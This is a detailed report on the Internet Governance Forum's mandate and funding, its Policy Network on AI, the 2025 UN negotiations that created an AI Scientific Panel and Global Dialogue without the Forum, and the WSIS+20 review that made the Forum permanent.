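# The WSIS+20 review and whether the Internet Governance Forum should govern AI

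## What the Internet Governance Forum is and how it took up AI, 2005 to 2025

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting on Internet policy, open to anyone, including officials, companies, engineers, academics and campaigners. Governments agreed to create it in November 2005 at the Tunis meeting of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit that had first met in Geneva in 2003. The Forum first met in Athens a year later, and its programme has included sessions on AI since 2017. When UN member states began planning new international talks on AI in 2024, people close to the Forum argued that it was the natural host. The states set up separate bodies anyway, and the argument over which body should host which talks has continued since.

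The Forum cannot regulate AI under its mandate. It makes no rules, supervises nobody and cannot bind anyone. In this dispute, "governing AI" can therefore only mean hosting the discussion and trying to influence decisions that others make.

### A quarrel about control of the Internet

In 2005 the US government had final authority over the Internet's addressing system, which lets computers find each other and gives websites endings such as .com. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), an American non-profit, had run the system since 1998 under contract to the US Department of Commerce. Other countries disliked this arrangement. Hans Klein, a public policy professor who spoke to RFE/RL (2005) from Tunis, said they objected because every state now depended on the system and the United States might mismanage it through neglect.

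The leaders who met in Geneva could not settle the matter and asked the UN Secretary-General to set up an expert group. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005), made up of 40 people from governments, companies and civil society, agreed that the world needed a new place where everyone could discuss Internet policy on an equal footing. Bodies such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, left out most developing countries, and other global institutions were too narrow in scope or excluded non-governmental participants. The group did not agree on oversight and instead listed four rival models. In one, a council of governments tied to the UN would take over the American role, with companies and civil society as advisers. A second was much the same. The most elaborate would create three new bodies, including a successor to ICANN linked to the UN. The remaining model had no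 oversight body.

At Tunis, China and Iran wanted to move control to an international body linked to the UN. The United States refused, arguing that an international system would tangle the Internet in bureaucracy and give power to states with less regard for free speech. The EU took a position between the two, and the United Nations recorded it as advocating "a new co-operation model". Negotiators reached a deal the night before the summit opened. It let the United States keep its oversight of ICANN and promised the other parties a forum for discussion and a separate process of "enhanced cooperation", in which governments would deal with international Internet policy as equals.

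The chief American negotiator, David Gross, stressed that the accord "created no new international organizations", as DW reported in *US Retains Control of Internet Traffic System* (2005). Willie Currie of APC, a civil society network, attributed the outcome to the balance of power between states. The working group had wanted a forum however the oversight question was settled, but the Forum was largely a concession to the side that lost on oversight, which explains why the governments that agreed to it gave it so little power.

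Even the summit's spokeswoman, Sarah Parkes, admitted to RFE/RL that the result sounded "a bit like a toothless tiger". James Love, an Internet policy expert who was in Tunis, defended it. He argued that if governments regularly discuss problems with business and civil society, they will end up discussing solutions too, and some of those discussions will lead to norms. Twenty years later, this is still the best argument for the Forum, and it is also the argument for giving the Forum a role in AI.

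### What the Forum may do

Governments set out the Forum's mandate in paragraphs 72 to 78 of the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). Paragraph 72 lists twelve tasks, most of which amount to discussion, such as debating policy issues, exchanging best practices, helping developing countries take part and publishing the proceedings. The seventh task, the strongest, allows the Forum to identify new problems early, alert the public and the relevant organisations, and issue recommendations "where appropriate". The Forum may also take up issues that no existing body handles and help different bodies talk to each other.

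Under paragraph 77, the Forum has no oversight function, cannot replace existing institutions, and has no say in the technical running of the Internet. It is to be "a neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process". The other paragraphs are mostly procedural. The Secretary-General should keep the structure light, invite all stakeholders, report to member states, and consult participants within five years on whether the Forum should continue.

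It is unclear whether AI falls within this mandate. The 2005 negotiators did not mention it in their chapter on Internet governance, which they defined as the development by governments, companies and civil society, each in their own role, of shared rules, norms and programmes that "shape the evolution and use of the Internet". A chatbot that people reach through a browser plausibly counts as use of the Internet, but a diagnostic model inside a hospital scanner is a harder case. The Forum's planners read the mandate broadly. In a strategy paper for the Internet Governance Forum (2024), a working group of its advisory body wrote that there is "no dichotomy" between governing the Internet and governing digital technology. The group also suggested a new name, the "Digital Governance Forum", because the old one may confuse people about the scope, and so in effect concedes that the scope is open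 to doubt.

As long as no UN body had the job of hosting general talks on AI policy, the Forum could justify discussing AI by citing its task of taking up issues outside every other body's remit. Once such a body exists, critics can cite the word "non-duplicative" in the same mandate to argue that the Forum should stay out.

### How the Forum runs, and on whose money

The annual meeting lasts about a week, and anyone can attend for free, in person or online. More than 9,000 people took part in the June 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, according to the Internet Governance Forum (2025). A 40-member Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) plans the programme. "Multistakeholder" is UN jargon for having governments, companies, civil society and technical experts in the same discussion, and the MAG has members from each. The Secretary-General appoints the members and replaces a third of them every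 year.

The Forum has also had a Leadership Panel since 2022. The Secretary-General appoints ten of its members, and the other five sit by virtue of their office. Its job is to carry the Forum's ideas to decision-making bodies. In 2025 its chair was Vint Cerf, who helped design the Internet's basic protocols, and its vice-chair was the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

In 2025 the secretariat recognised 176 national, regional and youth forums, which organise themselves on the same principles as the IGF. Between annual meetings, volunteers work in several kinds of groups, including policy networks, each of which writes reports on a broad subject. The annual meeting produces no resolutions. Since 2017 its main product has been a set of "messages", a short digest of what participants said.

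The weak point is what happens to these documents afterwards. In the Internet Governance Forum's strategy paper, the planners admitted that parts of the mandate remained unfulfilled after nearly two decades, and that governments and international organisations lack structured ways to use what the Forum produces. They proposed points of contact with the bodies that write standards and negotiate policy. The admission carries some weight because the planners support the Forum.

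Money is the other weak point. The host government pays for the conference. A small secretariat in Geneva, under the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), depends on voluntary donations and gets nothing from the UN's regular budget, according to the Internet Governance Forum's information for donors. In 2013 the US State Department made a one-time donation of $350,000. *US State Dept Donates US$350K to UN-Led Internet Governance Forum* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2013) describes the recipient as "perennially cash-strapped". The forum's *Donors to the IGF Trust Fund* page lists Finland as the largest donor since 2006, followed by the European Commission, Germany and ICANN, the organisation whose supervision had started the dispute. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook have also donated. All the national governments listed are rich, which is awkward for a forum whose main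 selling point is the voice it gives to developing countries, though a list of donors doesn't show who sets the agenda.

The Forum was also provisional. The General Assembly renewed its first five-year mandate for another five years in 2010, and for ten more in December 2015. Digital Watch (2021), a digital policy news service, recounts that the 2015 negotiators worked on Internet governance until the early morning, as had happened in Tunis, and that they were still split between those who wanted governments in charge and those who wanted everyone to take part. The text in the Forum's mail archive (Internet Governance Forum, 2015) also said that the Forum should continue to show progress in its working methods. While AI was becoming a major diplomatic subject, the Forum was therefore running on a mandate due to lapse in 2025. The General Assembly made the Forum permanent only in December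 2025.

### The Policy Network on AI

The request for a standing AI group came from the 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa. In that year's messages, participants suggested that the Forum could be "a platform for developing cooperation mechanisms on artificial intelligence". They added that a policy network might review how sets of AI principles were working in practice, "with appropriate tools and metrics".

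Volunteers drafted the Internet Governance Forum's *Proposal for an IGF 2023-2024 Policy Network*, which called for the network to become "the institutional home for global policy research, debate and recommendations" on AI. The proposal noted that most existing frameworks came from the Global North, in English or related languages, and included a commitment to learn from the others. It set out a two-year cycle, with a report in 2023 and a set of shared principles in 2024, in time to feed into the Global Digital Compact, the digital policy agreement that UN member states adopted in September 2024.

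The Policy Network on AI (PNAI) was set up for one year in 2023 and had won two one-year renewals by 2025. It has no dedicated budget for putting its proposals into effect. *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025) explains in a footnote that publishing recommendations is how the members can make the case for resources or permanence, so each year's report on AI policy also serves partly as a request for renewal.

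The 2023 brief covered three subjects: interoperability of AI governance, gender and race, and the environment. The 2024 brief covered four, which the Internet Governance Forum's *PNAI Policy Brief 2024 has been published!* page lists as liability, environmental sustainability, interoperability and labour. Liability, meaning who pays when an AI system does harm, was not among the three subjects the members picked when they applied for renewal, but it came first in the brief's subtitle.

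Interoperability is a theme of both briefs. Countries need not have identical AI laws, but their rules should fit together well enough for a company or regulator to work across borders. The founding volunteers had already complained of a "plethora" of frameworks and promised to distil them. A year later, the network presented its recommendations at a main session of the Forum's October 2023 meeting in Kyoto. According to its title, the session was about how to "translate recommendations into action".

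The response seems to have been mostly praise. The Internet Governance Forum's *Proposal for an IGF 2024 Policy Network* reports that speakers praised the network's openness and its attention to the Global South, and that everyone agreed the work should continue. It mentions no government or organisation that committed to applying a recommendation. That same month, the network's members made "regulation interoperability" the first of their subjects for 2024. The second brief came out at the December 2024 meeting in Riyadh.

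The closest sign that a government or international body used the network's work is in the Global Digital Compact, where, by the network's own citation, paragraph 55(b) concerns making different approaches to AI governance compatible. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* page shows that the network sent a submission to the Compact's consultation in August 2024, a month before states adopted the text. But the shared theme does not establish whether either drew on the other. The network's 2025 brief, which has the word "impact" in its title, reviews all three years of its work. It lists meetings, reports and submissions, but names no government or body that had acted on a recommendation.

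Somebody may still have done so, since officials pick up ideas without crediting them, and a conversation in Kyoto may have changed a draft law somewhere. But the members were arguing for a permanent mandate, and a single documented user would have been their best evidence, so they probably did not know of one.

### The 2025 brief and its main request

In its third year the network turned from AI policy to its own future, with a 2025 brief on how it should change to be most effective as a place for dialogue on AI within the Forum. (In January 2025, its members had already asked for the UN's planned Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build on the Forum.) The advisory group approved the plan for the brief in February, and the network then gathered opinions in three ways.

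The first was a webinar on 3 June. The Internet Governance Forum's report *IGF in the Global AI Dialogue* (2025) lists 87 participants, including hosts and panellists. The panel had speakers from the OECD and the Swiss government alongside organisers of national and youth forums in Ghana, Cambodia and Myanmar. The audience's suggestions differed. One was for the network to merge all the Forum's AI messages into a single paper. Another was to use the Forum as a test bed for AI rules that other bodies had written. A third was for the network to stop being a group within the Forum and become a place where every organisation working on AI could coordinate.

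Three weeks later, on 25 June, the network held its session in Lillestrøm, called "Reimagining IGF's Role & Impact". The rapporteurs' report, *IGF 2025 Global AI Governance* (Nisar, Zunair and colleagues, 2025), gives no head count. Much of the discussion was about AI itself. Paloma Lara-Castro of the rights group Derechos Digitales presented research on Latin American governments that use AI in public services, often without transparency or any human rights assessment. Mario Nobile, the head of Italy's digital agency, wanted to blend different kinds of regulation. Researchers in the audience said they had trouble finding their way through overlapping frameworks, the same problem the network had taken up in 2023, and participants asked the network to promote shared standards that regions could adapt.

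The panel argued mainly that the Forum is worth protecting as an open venue, because visas, funding and language keep many people from the Global South out of intergovernmental AI meetings. Visas and air fares also make it hard to attend the Forum, but people who cannot travel can at least speak online. Nisar and colleagues report wide support for the Forum and the network as places for global coordination. That report calls for some caution, since the network held the session and its own rapporteurs wrote it up.

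The survey was the least substantial of the three. It ran from June to September and drew 24 responses, 20 of them from people already active in the Forum. It is a useful enough guide to what insiders want, but it provides almost no evidence that the wider world wants the Forum to do more on AI.

Organisers sent short starting texts for the brief to the mailing list about a week before the meetings to discuss them, took a full draft to members in October, invited written comments from the wider Forum community and published the brief in November. Its main request is that the Forum turn the network into a dedicated AI policy track, "a continuous, permanent, year-round thematic process" with "consistent resources". The members argue that the network could then move beyond discussion and become "a critical influence on global AI decision-making".

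The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence also proposed changes to how it works. It should recruit AI experts and respected researchers, bring in more technical people, and publish yearly data on who contributes, so that no region or group dominates. These proposals are sensible, and they suggest that the network has more policy enthusiasts than people who build or study AI systems. A permanent track would end the need for yearly renewal, but it would do less about the network's lack of a link to governments. To create one, the members suggest formal liaison or observer roles with bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, which would have to agree. The brief explicitly does not commit resources, and any money for a permanent track would have to come from the same voluntary trust fund as before.

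## New UN bodies for AI and the argument over where they should meet, 2024 to August 2025

UN member states had set up two new bodies for AI by the time the Policy Network published its brief in November 2025, and neither had a formal link to the Forum.

The idea came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of about 38 experts whom UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the group's September 2024 report recommended a scientific panel, similar to the one on climate change, and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise.

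The United States had tried to prevent this. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) describes a confidential American paper from that spring that called proposals for new UN panels and mechanisms "premature". The US and other delegations warned that a UN debate on AI governance could duplicate the World Summit on the Information Society and the Forum. That April, a Chinese diplomat instead called for the UN to be "the main channel for AI governance" in a process driven by member states. Some UN agencies were also unhappy because they felt they were already doing the work, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which ran a yearly AI summit.

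UN member states promised two new AI bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) restates the commitment to a multidisciplinary scientific panel to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, within the UN, for governments "and all relevant stakeholders". The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiation of the details from January to August 2025.

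### What the states created

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution applies only to non-military AI.

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call, gives "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. The Panel must review existing research and write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and it may add shorter thematic briefs if it sees a need. Its co-chairs discuss its work with the Assembly up to twice a year and present the report at the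 Dialogue.

The Dialogue meets once a year, for up to two days, alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. The programme has the Panel's report, thematic discussions, and a plenary for all participants with a segment for senior government figures. Its purpose is to discuss international cooperation and share lessons, so that AI serves the UN's development goals and helps close digital divides. The seven listed topics include safety, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the compatibility of different countries' rules, which the Policy Network had worked on since 2023. The Assembly placed the 2026 Dialogue alongside AI for Good, the ITU's summit in Geneva, and the 2027 Dialogue alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation (the STI Forum) in New York.

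Each year two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary. In these respects the Dialogue resembles a much shorter Internet Governance Forum with time reserved for ministers. In the second year, however, the co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, whereas the Forum's messages have no comparable route into a negotiation between states. At that review, states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

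### The Policy Network's proposal

The IGF Policy Network on AI (2025) sent the negotiators its own design in January. Its members drafted the design together and took comments from the Forum's advisory group first.

The members' main request was that the Dialogue "should be derived from the existing UN multistakeholder mechanism, particularly the IGF". It could meet each year in line with the Forum's annual meeting, with one open call for topics and another for sessions. A small secretariat would support both the Dialogue and the Panel and "work closely with the IGF Secretariat". Governments would take part alongside everyone else, and the members proposed no separate session for them.

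The network wanted similar arrangements for the Panel. An independent selection committee would advise the Secretary-General on candidates from every stakeholder group, including judges, giving extra weight to people with a research background. A Multistakeholder Advisory Committee would support both new bodies and review the Panel's priority themes. Its members would serve three-year terms, with about a third replaced each year, much like the Forum's advisory group. The Panel would also have a "formal coordination mechanism" with the Forum.

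The members suggested that the Dialogue publish papers recommending a "generally recognized minimum framework for AI governance", which would go well beyond the Forum's own messages.

The submission argues less thoroughly for making the Forum the base. It cites existing structures, cost and the danger of "process proliferation", but gives no figures and doesn't compare possible hosts. It also names AI for Good and UNESCO's forum on AI ethics as platforms to draw on. The negotiators could therefore accept much of the advice, by using an existing UN event and adding few new structures, and still choose AI for Good.

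### The Forum's absence from the drafts

The Forum's name does not appear in the elements paper, the first full text (the "zero draft"), the second, third and fourth revisions, or the final resolution. It is also absent from *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary of the first revision by the digital policy project CADE.

The Forum's best opening came in the elements paper of 28 February, in which Costa Rica and Spain suggested that the Dialogue seek synergies with the UN's other AI initiatives "with a view to combining existing meetings and fora". Two weeks later the G77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, said they "strongly reject" this idea. The zero draft of 19 March, which the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced with comments, kept the synergies but dropped the reference to combining meetings.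 The timing suggests that the bloc's objection was decisive, though other delegations may have objected in private.

Delegations went through the zero draft five times in April and May, according to the timeline in the UN's *Panel y Diálogo sobre Inteligencia Artificial*. The UN (2025) published further revisions in June and July.

| Version | Where the Dialogue would meet | What would come out of it, besides summaries | Text or summary |
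|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | New York in September 2025, Geneva in 2026; states could offer to host later ones | Nothing further | ICC |
| First revision, 15 May | AI for Good in 2026; a new "Plenary on AI" under the Assembly would choose later venues | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt, prepared when the Dialogue met in New York | CADE |
| Second revision, 4 June | AI for Good in 2026, STI Forum in 2027 | A chapter on AI in the Compact's review | UN |
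| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with Geneva and New York alternating | An Assembly resolution on AI governance | UN |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same | A declaration negotiated by governments | UN |
| Resolution, 26 August | The same | Consultations on "common understandings" | UN General Assembly |

The venues barely changed after early June, but every version revised the Dialogue's outcome. Governments seem to have cared more about what the Dialogue might commit them to than about which event it would be held alongside.

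No draft gives a reason for choosing Geneva and New York, but the objections on record explain much of the choice. In March, the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) opposed moving an annual Dialogue to a different location each year, because this would make it harder for developing countries to take part. The Forum moves every year, and its last three meetings had been in Kyoto, Riyadh and Lillestrøm, so this condition alone nearly ruled it out. Geneva and New York are the UN's two main diplomatic centres, where most governments already keep staff.

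Seven civil society organisations and three researchers also preferred Geneva. In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), they objected to holding the first Dialogue in New York because of the geopolitical climate and the risks to activists from developing countries, and asked for "more inclusive and safe venues such as Geneva". The next draft moved the first Dialogue to Geneva. Only an informal launch meeting, in September 2025, remained in New York.

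AI for Good could also attract ministers. The ITU held its own AI Governance Dialogue there on 10 July 2025. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reported that ministers and other senior officials joined more than ten thousand people from around 170 countries. The Forum's expiring mandate probably counted against it as a host for 2026 and 2027, although none of the public statements mentions this.

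### Duplication and cost

The complaint about duplication had the widest support, but its supporters had different existing bodies in mind, so agreeing with it gave negotiators no particular reason to choose the Forum. ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories wanted the Dialogue to complement existing AI discussions and feed them into the Forum "as the main forum", a status they said the Compact had affirmed. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, wanted the Dialogue held as part of existing dialogues, or alongside them, such as those of the WSIS process. Among business groups, the ICC recommended links with the OECD and asked whether the Dialogue was meant to replace the series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. The technology industry association CCIA (2025) also named the OECD, along with the EU.

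The G77 and China replied that the Dialogue was potentially "a unique platform" and that they did not want it "relegated to a coordination mechanism" for other UN initiatives. The bloc objected to merging the Dialogue with other meetings, but not to holding it near them. In February, a G77 statement had asked for a Dialogue "aligning with key UN meetings". The final arrangement, a separate body that meets alongside another conference, fits both statements.

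The Policy Network's argument about cost is hard to assess. The UN's *General Assembly* (2025) transcript records that, just before the adoption, a Secretariat official estimated the extra cost at $12,800 for 2025 and $60,000 to $100,000 a year after that. The estimate excluded travel, which donors were expected to cover, and several meetings whose cost could not yet be estimated. Britain called the lack of clarity regrettable. But even if the actual cost is many times higher, it isn't obvious that the Forum would have been cheaper, because its secretariat depends on donations and the Dialogue already saves money by being held alongside another event.

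### Equal states or equal participants

The more serious disagreement was about the standing of governments relative to other participants. The Forum's supporters valued its existing community, in which everyone joins the discussion on the same terms. The signatories of the ARTICLE 19 letter warned that a "government-centric approach" to the Panel would undermine the open practice of the past 20 years, and they did not want the Dialogue to produce texts negotiated by governments. The ICC objected to the zero draft's description of the Dialogue as "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder" because the phrase might suggest two separate sets of talks.

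In a January statement, the G77 and China asked for a "strong intergovernmental foundation" that would shape the Dialogue's format, location and participation. By March they were proposing two separate tracks, one for governments to discuss regulation and standards and another for academics, companies and civil society to discuss technical and ethical issues. The resolution is a compromise, with a single mixed plenary that includes a segment for governments.

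Supporters of a new body also appealed to equality, in this case between states. On the web page of the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the organisers promise that "every country has a seat at the table". Unequal participation is a real problem. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant international work on AI. This is a strong argument against leaving the subject to the G7 or the OECD, but a weak one against the Forum, because any government can attend it.

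The Forum's main disadvantage is that ministers have little reason to attend a meeting that makes no decisions and leads to no negotiation. Natorski argues that even when AI talks include other participants, states keep the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiation and the follow-up. If so, an open discussion that governments neglect will have little influence, however good it is. The Dialogue's government segment and its link to the 2027 review at least give governments a reason to attend.

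Another argument for the Dialogue was its link to scientific evidence. The ICC welcomed a Panel and a Dialogue that would work "in tandem". But the Panel could just as well have presented its report at the Forum, and the Policy Network had asked for a formal connection between the two.

A better argument for a new body is that much of AI policy is not Internet policy. Natorski classes AI with electricity and the steam engine as a technology that affects nearly everything. He observes that international agreements present it as the start of a new era, which helps to justify creating new institutions or overhauling old ones. The Dialogue's remit includes access to high-performance computing, which goes beyond the Forum's original business. The Forum's planners had countered in 2024 that Internet and digital governance cannot be separated. The American paper of that year suggested instead that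 the UN's food agency look at AI in food security and its weather agency at AI in forecasting. If AI affects every field, specialised agencies have a claim to much of the work, which weakens the case for a single new venue as well as for the Forum.

### The adoption

No delegation called for a vote in August, but several had reservations. The EU said the process had been "tougher than expected" and that it was not entirely satisfied with the text. Its priorities had been the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to all stakeholders. The G77 and China joined the consensus but warned others not to mistake their flexibility for a willingness to compromise on core priorities, above all helping developing countries build AI capacity. Iran went further and said the role of non-governmental participants must remain "supportive, complementary". Russia wanted the ITU to lead on technical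 standards. Argentina dissociated itself from the resolution.

The United States also joined the consensus, but it rejected "global governance" of AI and saw no need for governments to agree on common understandings. In 2024 its diplomats had cited the Forum as a reason not to create new bodies. Under a new administration, they objected to the UN having a role in AI governance at all, and by February 2026 the UN was reporting that they had called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach". The Forum had lost its most powerful advocate in this argument. The EU did not take over that role, and its statement at the adoption did not mention the Forum.

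## The twenty-year review: a permanent Forum and a separate section on AI, March to December 2025

While Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the new AI bodies, UN member states also had to decide whether the Forum would continue after 2025, as part of their twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS+20). The review ended on 17 December 2025 with resolution 80/173, which made the Forum permanent and dealt with AI in a separate section that does not mention the Forum.

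The UN General Assembly's *Modalities for the overall review by the General Assembly* (2025), which passed without a vote on 25 March, set the rules for the review. Two ambassadors would lead negotiations among governments, ending in a high-level meeting on 16 and 17 December. Everyone else could give their views in informal consultations, as CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on WSIS+20 review modalities* (2025) explains. On 26 March, several non-governmental groups asked the UN to livestream the governments' talks, but governments negotiated the final text behind closed doors.

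The two ambassadors, Suela Janina of Albania and Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya, published an outline in June and collected reactions over the summer. Digital Watch's *Report on WSIS+20 Open Consultations* (2025) counts 66 speakers at an online session on 29 July and notes broad agreement on a permanent mandate and sustainable funding for the Forum. An open consultation probably attracts the Forum's supporters, but governments didn't object to a permanent mandate later either.

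### Five drafts

Janina and Lokaale issued the first full text, the zero draft, on 29 August, according to CADE's *Zero Draft of WSIS+20 outcome document made available* (2025). The Assembly had set up the Panel and the Dialogue only three days earlier. In the copy the ITU circulated, the section on AI is already separate from the one on Internet governance. One sentence makes the Forum permanent, and another invites the Secretary-General to propose ways of funding it.

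The revision of 7 November, the United Nations' *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), left the Forum's status and funding unchanged. On AI, the ambassadors dropped an opening paragraph about possible harm to jobs, the environment and human rights. They also added a sentence to the section on the Forum, in which they asked the Forum to involve developing countries more in discussions on "Internet governance and emerging technologies". The added sentence attracted little notice, but it is now among the best textual support for the Forum's work on AI.

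In its 3 December draft, the United Nations (2025) said that UN DESA would keep running the secretariat, with "appropriate staffing and resources". It also asked the Secretary-General for a proposal to combine "core UN funding and voluntary contributions", a big step for a secretariat that had always depended on donations.

Non-governmental groups had one more online consultation on 8 December, according to a calendar from EuroDIG (2025), the European dialogue on Internet governance. Governments began their final talks the next day. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a retired professor and former ICANN board member who is sympathetic to the Forum, writes in CircleID's *WSIS+20* (2025) that most governments seemed fairly satisfied with the draft until they went through it line by line. By 11 December, he writes, they had bracketed most of its 127 paragraphs, the usual way to mark disagreement.

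The ambassadors then sent out a third revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless somebody objects before a deadline. Several governments objected to a total of 55 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document. A fourth revision, on 13 December, also met opposition. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, then produced the final compromise overnight, in time for the opening of the high-level meeting on 16 December.

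| Version | Description of the Forum | Forum's future funding | Talks among governments at the Forum | Wording on the new AI bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 29 August | A "unique platform" | Secretary-General to make proposals | None | "Welcome" for the work on both |
| First revision, 7 November | The same | The same | None | The same |
| Second revision, 3 December | A "unique and global platform" | Proposal for a mix of core UN money and donations | None | The same |
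| Third revision, 11 December | The same | The same | Forum to consider a segment for governments and other groups | The same |
| Fourth revision, 13 December | The "primary" platform | Proposal for "sustainable funding", with no mix specified | Forum to work on a segment among governments, open to everyone | "Note" for the Panel, "welcome" for the Dialogue |
| Resolution, 17 December | The same | The same | Forum to work on a "dialogue among Governments", with everyone taking part | The same |

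The draft of 13 December (United Nations, 2025) gave the Forum a better title and dropped the reference to core UN funding. Kleinwächter points out that states had already called the Forum the primary multistakeholder platform for Internet governance in the Global Digital Compact, so the title was a smaller gain than it looks. There is no public explanation for dropping the funding reference.

American objections probably account for the weaker language on AI. Until 13 December, governments would have "reaffirmed" the Compact's approach to AI governance and "welcomed" the work on the Panel. In the final text they only "note" both. Both are among the references that the United States opposed by name when it explained its position at the adoption. It did not name the Dialogue, which is still "welcomed".

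After the third revision, the United States also signalled that it would probably call for a vote in New York. It had already voted against a preparatory resolution in Geneva in April. According to Kleinwächter, leading American technology organisations then wrote to the State Department asking the government to keep supporting the Forum and the multistakeholder approach. On 17 December the United States was the last to speak before the Assembly turned to the resolution, and it did not ask for a vote. It is not known whether the letter changed the government's position, but the episode suggests that the Forum still had influential supporters in American industry after Washington stopped advocating for it on AI.

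### Permanence and its price

Supporters wanted permanence mostly for practical reasons. While the Forum's mandate kept coming up for renewal, nobody could plan far beyond the next deadline. In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, written for the Internet Society, a non-profit that helps to fund the Forum, Rosas (2025) writes that the Forum's community can now plan for the long term, including "sustainable financing and a clear program path".

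Other supporters spoke at the adoption, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). India said permanence should make developing countries' participation more predictable. The Africa ICT Alliance, a group of technology businesses and associations, wanted to use the Forum to review the summit's agreements and the Compact together, so that countries wouldn't have to do the same work twice.

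One drawback of permanence, which none of these speakers mentioned, is that the Forum no longer has to show results to win renewal. The new resolution requires it to send the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development a yearly report on its improvements, but this puts less pressure on it than the prospect of closure. The next high-level review is in 2035.

The Secretariat estimated that the paragraphs on the Forum's status and secretariat would cost about $1.43 million, apparently for 2026 alone. Of this, $1,266,400 was for UN DESA, including six posts. The Secretariat warned that all of this depended on the UN having enough cash. No government objected to the cost at the adoption. The United States complained about "more bureaucracy", but gave an AI fellowship as its example. The only possible sign that any state had reservations about paying for the Forum is the missing phrase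 about core UN funding.

The estimate is far above the Secretariat's partial estimate in August for the Panel and the Dialogue. The two figures are not really comparable, because the Forum needs staff whichever body hosts the AI talks, but they do not support the Policy Network's claim that building on the Forum would save money.

### How much weight governments should have

The serious objections concerned the role of governments. The G77 and China had wanted to strengthen the Forum rather than replace it, according to CADE's *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review*. But they also wanted to formalise "enhanced cooperation", the separate process among governments that the Tunis summit had promised. Twenty years later, this process still doesn't exist, and two UN working groups on it have produced only what Kleinwächter calls controversial reports.

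Some governments therefore tried to get a version of it inside the Forum. According to Kleinwächter, they wanted a governmental track with a mandate to negotiate recommendations, which the Forum's supporters considered unacceptable. The EU and others stressed the Forum's openness, according to *WSIS+20* (2025) by Global Partners Digital, a digital rights group that helped coordinate civil society during the review.

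The compromise is paragraph 101 of the resolution, which asks the Forum to work on "establishing and facilitating a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". How this would work in practice is unclear. Global Partners Digital leaves open whether it will amount to more than the Forum's existing track for parliamentarians.

At the adoption, Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that the language on a segment for governments had become weaker. India supported the Forum's open approach but insisted on the "primary role of states" in global decision-making. Saudi Arabia recalled the 2005 paragraphs on governments' responsibilities. Iran went furthest, complaining that the document treats the Forum "as a substitute rather than a complement" to enhanced cooperation. The complaint has some basis. The Assembly makes the Forum permanent and calls for more staff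 for it, but on enhanced cooperation, paragraphs 91 and 92 only reaffirm the earlier promise and recall a working group, without setting up anything new.

None of these countries opposed a permanent Forum. They objected to getting it without a stronger place for governments.

By winning this argument, the Forum's defenders may have given up a chance to strengthen it as a host for AI talks. A governmental track would have given ministers a reason to attend, which the Forum had lacked. But it would also have put governments in charge of whatever the Forum recommended, and the Forum would then have lost much of what set it apart from the Dialogue.

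### What the Policy Network asked for

The zero draft asked the Secretary-General to set up an AI research programme, aimed mainly at developing countries, and a fellowship to train government officials, both within existing UN resources. Members of the Forum's own Policy Network on AI discussed their response on 29 September, according to the minutes in the Internet Governance Forum's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Multistakeholder Working Group Meeting VI in 2025* (2025). They wanted to point out that their network already existed and was ready to take part, and they planned to send their input on 3 October.

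The IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (2025) offered itself as "a hub in capacity building and research efforts on AI". It cited its access to national and regional forums around the world, its links with parliamentarians and judges, its channels to UN agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO, and the recommendations it had published since 2023. It was asking for much less than in January, when it wanted the Global Dialogue to grow out of the Forum.

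On 3 December the ambassadors gave the research and training work to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which coordinates UN agencies, rather than to the network. The next draft, from the United Nations, added a survey of what the UN system already offers and a report to the first Global Dialogue in 2026. The final text keeps this arrangement and does not name the network.

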